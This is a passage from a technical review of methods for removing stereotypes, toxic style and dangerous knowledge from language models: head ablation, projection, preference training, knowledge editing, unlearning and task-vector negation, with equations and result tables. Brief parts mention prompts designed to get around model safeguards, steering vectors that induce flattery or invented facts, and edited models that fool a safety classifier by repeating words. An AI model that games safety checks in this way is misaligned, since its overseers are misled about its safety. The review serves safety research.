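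This is the best result here for separating stereotypes from legitimate knowledge, and it depends on someone listing both. The penalties protect the kinds of statement the developer thought of, and the steps in the gender retention scores suggest that the test contained only a few dozen true statements. Fairness Stamp also leaves the original weights in place, so anyone who has the model can delete the added network and restore the old associations.

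### Removing part of an attention head

Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tried to make a smaller cut than switching off whole heads. The method, ROBIN, ranks heads by how sensitive they are to sentences that differ only in a gendered pronoun. For each selected head, it subtracts the outputs for the "he" and "she" versions of up to 400 sentences and finds the four directions in which they differ most. If the rows of $V$ are these directions, the new output of the head is

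$$x'=x-V^\top Vx$$

This is the ablation of a single direction, extended to four. The rest of the head's output stays as it was.

Jahan applied this to 20 heads in BERT, GPT-2 and a smaller version of each. The bias measure was the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence in "he" and in "she" in the same sentence. In GPT-2, the gap fell from 15.3 to 9.8 and perplexity rose from 71.4 to 75.6. Switching off 20 whole heads gave a similar gap of 10.5 but raised perplexity to 96.3. The two methods selected mostly the same heads, so the larger rise in perplexity comes mainly from removing more of each head, which shows that these gender-related heads have other functions too.

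Jahan calculated the final bias score on the same sentences used to choose the heads and directions, which favours the method. On StereoSet, GPT-2's stereotype score rose slightly, from 60.2% to 61.7%. The directions also come from the difference between a head's outputs for "he" and "she", which captures grammatical gender in general, not only the link between gender and occupation. Removing them might lower the probability of "she" after "The queen said that". Perplexity on encyclopaedia text would barely change as a result, because few of the tokens are gendered pronouns. A control like Shan and Mueller's name test would show whether ROBIN removes the stereotype or weakens the model's general ability to handle gender.

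Testing whether a stereotype has been permanently removed is harder than testing whether a fact has. Deeb and Roger could retrain a model on some facts and test it on others because the facts could not be inferred from one another. Ordinary text about nurses, however, helps a model learn how gender and occupation go together, which affects what it predicts about doctors. If a model retrained on such text began to favour "he" for doctors again, the test could not show whether it had recovered the old association or learned a new one. Retraining on material that mentions no people, such as program code, would avoid this problem. But if the preference for "he" did not return, the code might simply have been too unrelated to bring back an association the model still held.

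## Toxic style: a disposition expressed along directions

Toxic style, unlike a stereotype, has no particular subject. A model can write abusively about a neighbour, a football club or a piece of software, in sentences that appear nowhere in its training data. A developer therefore has to reduce the probability of abusive writing, with no specific passage to match or answer to correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) reports that when GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) was given harmless openings, an automated detector rated 4.2% of its continuations as toxic. A single polite answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the disposition, since at that rate about two in three batches of 25 continuations would contain at least one toxic one.

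If the same tendency shows up whatever the topic, the model may represent it as a direction. In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) looked for such a direction in BERT. Researchers who study gender can swap "he" and "she" in a sentence and subtract one representation from the other, but "idiot" has no polite counterpart, so Wang and colleagues blanked out the abusive words in sentences such as "you're a complete idiot if that's what you think" and compared the two versions. They then found the few directions that best explained the differences across many sentences. After they removed these directions, almost none of the representations still counted as toxic.

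They also pointed out that the goal differs from the one for gender. A developer who corrects a gender bias wants the model to end up midway between male and female, but a sentence midway between abusive and polite is still abusive. They deliberately did not test generated text, so their result shows that BERT encodes toxicity in a few directions, but not that these directions cause a model to write abuse.

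### Subtracting and projecting out a direction

Suppose that an activation consisted of only two numbers and that toxicity varied along $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$, a vector of length 1. The activation $h=(5,5)$ then has a toxicity score of $h\cdot w=3+4=7$. Steering subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction, for example five times $w$:

$$h-5w=(5,5)-(3,4)=(2,1)$$

The new score is 2. Projecting out the direction, which is the ablation of a direction described earlier, subtracts exactly as much of $w$ as the activation contains:

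$$h-(h\cdot w)\,w=(5,5)-(4.2,\,5.6)=(0.8,\,-0.6)$$

This brings the score to zero. The two operations differ most on harmless text. The activation $(4,-3)$ already scores zero, so projection leaves it unchanged, but subtracting $5w$ turns it into $(1,-7)$, which scores −5. Steering applied to every input can push the activations of ordinary sentences to values that never occurred in training.

Projection has side effects too. If the first of the two numbers happened to encode informality, projection would have cut it from 5 to 0.8, because informality and toxicity are not at right angles in this example. To limit such damage, *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) makes the strength adjustable:

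$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\beta Ph$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of $h$ that lies along the toxic direction or directions. Setting $\beta=1$ removes that part entirely (full projection), and $\beta=0.5$ would lower the score in the example from 7 to 3.5.

### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues connected a direction of this kind to what a model writes. They ran GPT-2 medium on 561,808 online comments with toxicity labels and trained a probe on the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then found the 128 value vectors in the model's MLP blocks whose directions were closest to the probe's. Unlike the probe, these vectors are part of the model and help produce its text. Lee and colleagues compared them with the vocabulary and found that different vectors promoted different kinds of abuse. One in layer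 12 made "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" more likely, one in layer 13 promoted "losers" and "filthy", and one in layer 16 promoted "disgrace" and "coward".

To test whether these vectors affect the output, they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer while the model continued the 1,199 toxic prompts. The detector's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.453 for the unmodified model. Subtracting one of layer 19's value vectors lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. With the layer-19 vector subtracted, the model completed "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of an obscenity, which is still rude but harder for a detector to pick out.

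The experiment shows that the direction can control the model's wording, but it reveals less about how the model comes to be abusive. Subtracting a fixed vector so close to the output works much like lowering the score of each abusive word by a fixed amount, whatever the earlier layers were doing.

### What preference training changes

Lee and colleagues compared steering with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train models towards the kind of answers that people prefer. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. They built 24,576 such examples from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2's own most likely continuation served as the preferred one, and a continuation steered towards abuse served as the rejected one. The loss is

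$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If $\beta=1$ and training doubles the probability of the polite continuation and halves that of the abusive one, the bracket becomes $\log 4$ and the loss falls to $-\log 0.8$, about 0.22. The loss depends only on how these probabilities compare with the original ones, so training can lower it without removing the mechanisms that produce abuse.

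DPO reduced toxicity to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every component, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means the same direction). Tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream, so it matched the toxic keys less well and the coefficients on the toxic value vectors fell. Lee and colleagues concluded that the trained model bypasses its toxic vectors, and they found the change easy to reverse. In this report's terms, DPO suppressed the model's toxicity without removing it.

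If this account were complete, turning down the toxic value vectors by hand should reproduce most of the effect of DPO. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, first released as *Ablation is not enough to emulate DPO*). In each original model, they set the coefficients of the 256 most toxic neurons (key-value pairs) to their average values after DPO. The table gives the toxicity scores.

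| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the effect of DPO in GPT-2 medium, but for only about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from neurons that nobody would have called toxic. The amount that neuron $i$ adds along the toxic direction is

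$$m_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$$

and either factor can be negative. In these models, the function that computes $m_i$ lets small negative values through instead of cutting them off at zero. A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity, with $v_i\cdot w=-1$, and whose coefficient is −0.1 therefore adds 0.1 in the toxic direction. Moving that coefficient to −0.05 halves the contribution. About half the neurons in the three larger models have negative coefficients, as do 87% of those in GPT-2 medium, so many small adjustments of this sort are available.

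Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that DPO had moved away from toxicity into four groups, according to the signs of the two factors. Together the groups contain 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, so they are a way of sorting neurons rather than four parts of the network. Changing all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models, probably because this left out the neurons that DPO had moved toward toxicity. The more important finding is that DPO makes small changes to many neurons. Yang and colleagues then imitated this without training by shifting the coefficients of 55% of the neurons by 1% each in the less toxic direction. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO in Llama and more than DPO in the other three models, though the model's continuations matched real Wikipedia text slightly less closely.

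The two papers disagree about which neurons account for the drop in toxicity after preference training, but they agree that the training leaves the capacity for abuse in place. The later paper's findings imply that removal is harder, because deleting every neuron on a list of toxic ones would leave most of the disposition untouched.

### A subspace shared across layers

In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) removed up to 500 of the most toxic value vectors from GPT-2 medium, which lowered its toxicity score by no more than 0.08. They attribute this to the way an MLP block adds up thousands of vectors, since a sum of individually harmless vectors can still point in a toxic direction. When they flipped the signs of the coefficients so that every neuron pushed away from the probe direction, the score dropped almost to zero, and it came close to 1 when every neuron pushed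 towards that direction.

They therefore targeted the direction itself. For each layer, they compared the MLP outputs for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and extracted the directions in which the pairs differed most. These directions corresponded to swear words in the middle layers, and to unrelated words or punctuation in the lowest and highest layers. The five most toxic directions, from layers 14 to 21, were nearly parallel, which suggests that the model uses the same direction at several depths.

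Another of their arguments for a shared direction is weaker. They added 100 times the direction from layer 14 to the average activations of layers 1 and 24, compared the results with the vocabulary, and found that swear words ranked highest. An addition that large will dominate the comparison in any layer, whether or not the layer normally uses the direction.

Their method, GloSS, keeps the candidate directions whose closest words overlap most with a list of bad words, and condenses them into a small set of perpendicular directions $d_1,\dots,d_r$. It then projects these out of the weights:

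$$W_V'=\left(I-\sum_{i=1}^{r}d_id_i^\top\right)W_V$$

This permanently changes every value vector in the same way that the earlier example changed the activation $(5,5)$. After the edit, the edited MLP blocks can no longer write anything along the toxic directions, though the attention heads still can. The edit removed only 4 of 1,024 directions in GPT-2 medium and 45 of 4,096 in Mistral-7B. Toxicity fell from 0.480 to 0.208 in GPT-2 medium and from 0.425 to 0.271 in Mistral-7B.

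GloSS also beat DPO in these tests, but Duan and colleagues trained their DPO models on only 2,000 pairs. Their DPO version of GPT-2 medium had a toxicity score of 0.363, while Lee and colleagues' version, trained on more data, cut toxicity by more than half. Absolute scores from different papers are also not comparable. On the same 1,199 prompts, the unmodified GPT-2 medium scores 0.453, 0.545 and 0.480 in the three papers because the teams scored the output differently.

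*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the work, covers models of up to 14 billion parameters. Like the first version, it compares the edit with the removal of a random subspace of the same size. It adds a comparison with Self-Examination, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and has the model check its own answer for harm.

| Model | Original | Toxic subspace removed | Random subspace removed | Self-Examination |
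|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.253 | 0.462 | 0.243 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.245 | 0.413 | 0.248 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 | 0.228 | 0.414 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.214 | 0.473 | 0.242 |

Removing random directions barely changed toxicity, so the choice of directions matters. In two of the four models, however, Self-Examination lowered toxicity about as much as GloSS did, and it left perplexity practically unchanged, while GloSS raised Llama's from 9.71 to 11.16. The advantage of GloSS is that its edit stays in the weights when someone else runs the model.

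The edit also shows that toxicity is entangled with other things the model has learned. Duan and colleagues could not apply it to all layers. Starting from layer 2 of Mistral-7B raised perplexity from 7.5 to 231.7, while starting from layer 3 raised it only to 9.7. Some of the directions that GloSS removes also promote words that aren't abusive. In GPT-J and OPT-6.7B, the second most toxic direction promotes "male" and "female" together with sexual terms. Removing it might make a model worse at answering questions about anatomy or sexual assault.

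### Steering only when it is needed

A developer can steer the model while it is writing, and only where toxic text seems likely, instead of editing its weights. *GAPS* (2026) compares steering that is always on with conditional methods, which check the activations first. At the same level of toxicity, the conditional methods had lower perplexity than constant steering. The version with the finest control also kept substantially more of Gemma-3 4B's general knowledge than the others did. On the smaller Qwen-3 1.7B, all the methods did about equally well on general knowledge, so this benefit may depend on the model.

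DExperts, the method that Surana and colleagues replicated, steers the word probabilities instead of the activations. It uses two extra copies of GPT-2 small, an expert trained on polite comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones:

$$P(x_t)\propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t)\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{anti}}(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1.5. If the anti-expert assigns an insult 16 times the probability that the expert does, the fraction is 1/16 and the insult's weight falls by a factor of 64. With DExperts running, every continuation scored below the threshold for toxicity, but each took about 2 seconds instead of 0.2.

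Surana and colleagues also tried openings from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that disparage minority groups without slurs or swearing. The safe share dropped to 98.5%. They interpreted this as brittleness, but they had also let the model write 30 tokens per continuation instead of 20, which gave it more chances to produce something harmful. However, the true share of harmful continuations may be higher than 1.5%, since automated detectors are worse at recognising polite hate speech. A typical ToxiGen sentence calmly states a stereotype, such as that most members of some group are poor because they do not value education. A method that finds its directions with a list of bad words, as GloSS does, is unlikely to catch such a sentence.

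### Edits that teach a model to refuse

Some researchers use "toxic" more broadly, for any harmful answer. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafeEdit, a benchmark that combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model passes if it gives a safe response, such as a refusal. An insulting refusal would therefore pass and polite instructions for counterfeiting money would fail, the opposite of how they would score on a test of abusive style.

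Their editing method, DINM, needs only one harmful request with a safe and an unsafe answer. It runs both answers through the model and chooses the layer where the internal states differ most:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}}=\arg\max_\ell\,\lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}}-h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert$$

It then trains only that layer's value vectors to make the safe answer more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's response to one ordinary request. The distance between the two states reflects every difference between the answers, including topic and tone, so a large distance does not establish that the layer causes harmful output.

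The edit used a single example, but its effect generalized widely. Averaged over four kinds of altered requests, the share of safe responses rose from 43.5% to 86.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral-7B. Stereotype edits, by contrast, rarely extended even to paraphrases of the edited sentence. Part of the reason may be that refusing is a general behaviour that suits any harmful question equally well. However, a model that refused every request or could no longer write would also get a perfect safety score.

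Both problems occurred in later tests. In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied DINM to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that 99.4% of responses were safe, on the same kind of average. But the edited model's answers to harmless instructions scored only 3.9 out of 100 for similarity to the original model's answers, and a measure of fluency fell from 7.89 to 1.20.

Their own method, ToxEdit, trains a classifier on the model's hidden states to recognise harmful requests. Only those requests pass through an edited copy of the MLP weights, and all others use the original weights. This gave 98.6% safe responses and a similarity of 95.4. Without the classifier, similarity fell to 6.7, so nearly all of the improvement comes from detecting when to intervene. By design, ToxEdit suppresses toxicity rather than removing it, because the original weights remain in the model.

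Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the output of edited models in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. In one example, a model answers a question about hacking a cash machine by repeating the word "Car", and a safety classifier labels the answer safe. They call this pseudo-detoxification. At one strong setting of DINM, three of the six models they tested (Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B) produced almost nothing but repetition on 50 test requests. Only Qwen2-7B stopped giving unsafe answers without noticeable repetition. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers.

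Dong and colleagues then counted repetitive answers as failures along with unsafe ones, and applied ten edits in a row. Failures fell steadily as edits accumulated only in Llama2-7B, and even Qwen2-7B deteriorated after more than eight edits. For most models, edits made in English also transferred poorly to the other eight languages. Wang and colleagues had argued that DINM makes a more permanent change than DPO because it alters the toxic weights themselves. These results suggest that DINM often alters the model's general ability to write instead.

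### Other dispositions

Yang and colleagues expect DPO to act through similar groups of neurons on other properties with two opposing sides, such as biased and unbiased text, but they did not test this. More direct evidence comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), an Anthropic study by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. They examined malice, flattery of the user and a tendency to invent facts in two open chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they instructed the model to show it in some answers and do the opposite in others, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

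Adding the resulting vector made a model show the trait without being told to, and subtracting it weakened the trait. Strong subtraction also lowered scores on general knowledge, much as strong steering against toxicity does. The tendency to invent facts illustrates why the choice of what to remove matters, because a developer could correct a thousand false statements without changing the tendency that produced them.

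These traits are harder to measure than swearing. Flattery has no distinctive vocabulary, so a list of bad words can't be used to confirm that a vector captures it. The study relied on another language model to grade the answers.

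## Can one removal method handle every kind?

Some of the methods described so far worked well on one kind of content and badly on another. ROME's edits to facts held up under almost every rewording of the question, for example, but its edits to stereotypes rarely survived a paraphrase. Results like these suggest a general argument:

1. Recited passages, facts, stereotypes and toxic style have different mechanisms.
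2. A removal method works only if it acts on the form that the content takes in the network.
3. No method acts on every form.
4. So no single method can deal with all four kinds.

Different mechanisms rule out a single removal method only if they differ in form, not just in location. A model may store two facts in different layers, yet ROME can edit both. "Single method" can also mean either one algorithm that a developer runs several times with different examples or one edit that removes everything at once. A developer might have the algorithm without having the edit.

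### Different tools on different models

Most of the evidence that the mechanisms differ comes from separate studies. Researchers studied recitation in GPT-Neo and Pythia with gradients and activation patching, facts in GPT-2 XL with causal tracing, and toxic style in GPT-2 medium with a linear probe. A linear probe yields a direction whatever property it is trained to detect, and causal tracing yields token positions and layers, so part of the contrast between "located" facts and "directional" toxicity may come from the tools.

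The kinds look less different when researchers apply a tool developed for one to another. Zhang, Shang and Li found a direction that detects recitation. Xu and colleagues applied causal tracing to stereotypes and found that MLP blocks stood out, as they had for facts. The curvature edit is one of the few tests to compare recitation and factual recall in the same model. It placed them on a scale of how rarely the model uses the weights, with no sharp boundary between them.

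Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that dangerous knowledge and toxicity need different unlearning methods because models represent them differently. They rely on the tracing work for facts and on Lee and colleagues' probe for toxicity. They also cite research which found that further training leaves the locations of facts largely unchanged but substantially changes the directions linked to refusal. But refusal differs from toxic style, because a model can refuse politely or insult someone while complying. The cited research also found that a direction for truthfulness stays stable, so directions are not always less stable than the locations of facts.

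Atil and colleagues also trained their own toxicity probes at several layers of Llama3.1-8B, using the activation at the last token of each text. Probes from neighbouring layers were moderately similar, as were those from the late layers, but most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Many dimensions contributed to the layer-11 probe, with weights between about −0.45 and 0.45. They conclude that the toxic direction rotates from layer to layer, so no single direction describes it at every depth. Duan and colleagues had found nearly parallel toxic directions in layers 14 to 21 of GPT-2 medium. The two results are compatible if the direction changes little in the later layers, although the models and methods also differ.

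Directions with a cosine of 0.4 are still related, since two random directions in this Llama model's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or less. More importantly, Atil and colleagues report no matching probes for dangerous knowledge, whose directions might rotate just as much. The rotation is a reason to intervene at several layers, but it does not show that toxicity differs from knowledge.

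The best evidence that these kinds differ comes from changing the prompt, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Replacing one word can cut short the recitation of a memorized text, while abusive writing continues when the topic changes. The kinds clearly differ in what triggers them, but it is less certain that they differ in the form they take inside the network, especially for facts and stereotypes.

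### A random target for knowledge

Atil and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a method has to suit the content. Their starting point is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. RMU adds a forget loss and a retain loss in the usual way, with $\alpha$ as the weight of the retain loss:

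$$\mathcal L_F=\mathbb E\sum_t\lVert M(t)-c\,u\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal L_R=\mathbb E\sum_t\lVert M(t)-M_0(t)\rVert^2$$

Here $M(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in a chosen layer, and $M_0(t)$ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ is a random direction of length 1, fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets the target's distance along $u$. On a text about cultivating viruses, the forget loss pulls every activation towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers get little usable information. The retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

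The result depends on $c$. Adaptive RMU, a later version, sets $c$ according to the length of the model's activations on the forget set instead of using a fixed value.

For dangerous knowledge, Atil and colleagues replaced both squared distances with a cosine loss. For the forget set, it is

$$\mathcal L_F=\mathbb E\sum_t\left(1-\frac{M(t)\cdot u}{\lVert M(t)\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the activation is $(3,4)$ and the target is $(6,8)$. The squared distance is $3^2+4^2=25$, so ordinary RMU would keep stretching the activation. The cosine loss is zero because the two vectors point in the same direction. Atil and colleagues expected direction to matter more than length for forgetting and for preserving the rest. They also used reinforcement learning to adjust $\alpha$ during training, since its best value varied widely. $\alpha$ ended at 0.41 for one model and 78 for another.

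To remove knowledge of virology with RMU, a developer needs only texts about virology and a layer whose activations the rest of the network depends on. Because RMU pushes those activations toward a random target, the developer doesn't have to know how the model represents virology. This weakens the claim that a removal method must act on the particular form of the content.

### Learned directions for toxicity

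When Atil and colleagues reused the knowledge objective on toxic text, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then designed a loss around their probes. If $w^i$ is the toxic direction that the probe found in layer $i$, and $M^i(x_{\text{last}})$ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text, the new forget loss is

$$\mathcal L_F=\mathbb E\sum_{i\in I}\left(M^i(x_{\text{last}})\cdot w^i\right)^2$$

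In the earlier two-number example, the activation $(5,5)$ had a toxicity score of 7, so it would add 49 to this loss. A score of −7 would also add 49, so training pushes the score towards zero rather than as far as possible towards the polite side. The set $I$ contained nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. With this loss, toxicity fell by 6–24%.

The tests covered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To combine forgetting and retained ability in one number, Atil and colleagues defined a score called S-unlearning:

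$$S=\bar U\cdot\bar R,\qquad \bar R=\frac{R-0.25}{0.75}$$

$R$ is accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Subtracting 0.25 removes the accuracy expected from guessing, and any negative result counts as zero. For toxicity, $\bar U$ is one minus the model's toxicity. For dangerous knowledge, $\bar U$ rises as accuracy on WMDP falls, again with a correction for guessing.

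A model with a toxicity of 0.2 and an MMLU accuracy of 55% scores $0.8\times0.4=0.32$. If an edit eliminated its toxicity but lowered its MMLU accuracy to 49%, the score would still be $1\times0.32=0.32$. Under this score, then, losing six points of MMLU accuracy exactly offsets removing all of this model's toxicity, a trade that many developers would not accept.

| Model | Knowledge: unedited | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: cosine loss | Toxicity: unedited | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: probe loss |
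|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The probe loss improved every model's toxicity score, while RMU improved none. But the gains over the unedited model were only 0.02 to 0.09. Atil and colleagues describe the improvement on Mistral as one of the two strongest, yet its combined score rose by just 0.02, which suggests that Mistral lost general knowledge along with its toxicity.

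Llama's score of 0.00 means that one of the two factors in the formula must be practically zero. $\bar U$ could reach zero only if the model answered every dangerous question correctly, so $\bar R$ must have collapsed. After unlearning, Llama scored about as well on MMLU as random guessing. The method designed for dangerous knowledge had destroyed the model's general knowledge too. Adaptive RMU did the same to Mistral, although on Llama it achieved the best knowledge score of any method, 0.32.

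### How much the test supports matching

If RMU failed on toxicity because toxicity has the wrong form, it should have succeeded on dangerous knowledge, which it was designed to remove. But on three of the four models it barely changed the knowledge score either. Mistral is the only model that fits this explanation, with a clear improvement in removing knowledge and none in removing toxicity. The failures on the other models could have a more ordinary cause, such as poor settings. In *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found RMU's settings hard to tune and could not get satisfactory results from it on Llama2-7B.

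The cosine version is a better case, since it raised the knowledge score on three models but hardly reduced toxicity when Atil and colleagues reused it. But the probe loss differs from it in several ways, since it replaces a random direction with learned ones, uses nine layers, and uses only the last token. In their test on Llama, changing one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, while changing groups of three or more reduced it further on average. Applying RMU to nine layers might therefore have reduced toxicity more without any probe. They also don't report testing the probe loss on dangerous knowledge. If it worked there too, it would be a candidate for a general method.

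The probe loss also uses extra information, because Atil and colleagues trained the probes on human labels from TRuST, a dataset of toxic text. They scored the models' output with a classifier from the same project, so the scores may be biased towards a method that has learned what TRuST's annotators consider toxic. Training also did not always lower the loss. In Olmo, the loss rose sharply in the late layers, and in Qwen it exceeded 80 in some of them, so these activations moved away from the intended zero. Toxicity still fell in both models, so the reduction did not come simply from removing toxic directions at every layer.

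Kadhe and colleagues got a better result from plain RMU. On Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral, it cut the share of toxic completions from 20.5% to 14.6% and left average accuracy on ten general tests unchanged. With texts on biology and computer security as the forget set, the same algorithm reduced accuracy on dangerous biology questions from 63.6% to 31.3%, where guessing would give 25%. RMU therefore worked on both toxicity and knowledge, but removed knowledge much more thoroughly. The toxicity test used ToxiGen, which contains calmly worded disparagement of minority groups, partly based on stereotypes, while Atil and colleagues used prompts that draw out overt abuse. That difference alone might explain why RMU did better here.

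Some content may be harder to remove because of how the model learned it, rather than what kind of content it is. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that the same unlearning methods worked better on the same kind of content when the training passages kept the material to forget separate from the material to keep. Toxic text may be hard to unlearn because it is entangled with the ordinary language in abusive sentences, rather than because of its form.

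A method that suppresses content may not need to match the form in which the model stores it. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* argues that gradient ascent works by distinguishing the target data from other text and suppressing the related output. If so, the model has to learn from the examples what to recognise, and how its weights store the content matters much less. Even for facts, tracing where the model stores them was a poor guide to the best layer to edit.

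The claim that a method must act on the form of the content is much more plausible for removal than for suppression, because removal has to change whatever the weights store. But Atil and colleagues measured the models' behavior after unlearning and did not try to recover the content, so their comparison is about suppression.

### The same algorithm with different data

Developers already use one algorithm for different targets. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that developers usually represent even an abstract target, such as a bias, as a set of example texts. The survey sorts training losses by whether the loss acts on the probability of particular texts, the whole output distribution, or activations. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) groups twelve methods similarly, with a separate family for training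 a model to refuse. All four kinds of content pass through activations and affect output probabilities, so a developer can apply any of these losses to any kind.

The broadest test of this idea in language models uses task-vector negation, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023. The developer first makes the problem worse by training a copy of the model on the unwanted material. The difference between the new and the old weights is the task vector, and the developer subtracts it from the original model:

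$$\tau=\theta_{\text{bad}}-\theta,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\lambda\tau$$

If training on abusive comments raises some weight from 0.50 to 0.56, negation with $\lambda=1$ lowers the original 0.50 to 0.44. The method relies on the assumption that moving the weights the opposite way also has the opposite effect on the model's text.

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, applied negation to toxicity, stereotypes and recitation. They also tested a refinement of the same name, which splits the weights into perpendicular components and subtracts the task vector only along the components where it is large, because they assume that small changes reflect general knowledge the model already had. Where suitable data exist, the refinement also trains the model on acceptable text of the same kind, such as polite comments.

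| Content | Model | $\lambda$ | Measure | Original | Negation | Ethos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic style | OPT-1.3B | 0.6 | Toxic outputs | 15.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gender stereotypes | GPT-2 1.5B | 2 | Stereotype score (50% is neutral) | 68.7% | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| Recited passages | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1 | Passages recited exactly | 44.7% | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Negation removed over 90% of the toxic outputs and exact recitations, but closed only about a third of the gap between the stereotype score and neutral. In the smallest GPT-2, the gender score barely changed, from 62.65% to 62.62%. This fits the earlier finding that stereotypes are hard to separate from legitimate knowledge, although the comparison is rough because each experiment used a different model and measure. The toxicity test used only 200 continuations of a single prompt, "I don't care if this is controversial". The recitation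 test used the beginnings of the passages as prompts, and Gao and colleagues do not report testing the shifted prompts that revived passages after other kinds of unlearning. None of the three experiments targeted factual recall.

Ethos's main advantage over negation was that it damaged the model less. In the toxicity test, negation raised perplexity from 12.5 to 16.6, while Ethos raised it only to 12.6. Most of that benefit came from the training on polite comments. When Gao and colleagues dropped this step, perplexity rose to 16.6, and when they kept it but dropped the filter, perplexity was 12.7. *Unmerge*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, gives a reason to distrust filters that keep the strongest components. It reports that these components also absorb what the unwanted and wanted data have in common.

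Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, dealt with this overlap by comparing the toxic task vector with those of seven other versions of Llama-2-7B, trained on material such as physics texts and general instructions. For each weight matrix, they looked for directions that all the task vectors share. If the columns of $U_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the changes in task vector $i$, then $P_i=U_iU_i^\top$ projects onto that span. The product $P_1P_2\cdots P_k$ leaves a direction unchanged if every task vector contains it, and otherwise shrinks or removes it. They treated directions that kept at least 85% of their length as shared, took them out of the toxic vector, and subtracted what was left.

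The algorithm targeted toxicity best when it used data unrelated to toxicity. The toxicity score on ToxiGen fell from 79.1% to 32.1%, compared with 73.1% after plain negation. Average accuracy on four general tests fell from 35.9% to between 34% and 35%, compared with 31.5% after plain negation.

Kadhe and colleagues had also applied plain negation to Llama-2-7B and tested it on ToxiGen. Toxic completions fell by 73%, from 16.0% to 4.3%, whereas in Damirchi and colleagues' experiment they fell by 8%. The two teams' starting figures differ, which shows that they prompted or scored the model differently. Since the same method on the same model can look excellent or nearly useless depending on the set-up, a gap of similar size between toxicity and knowledge is weak evidence that they need different methods.

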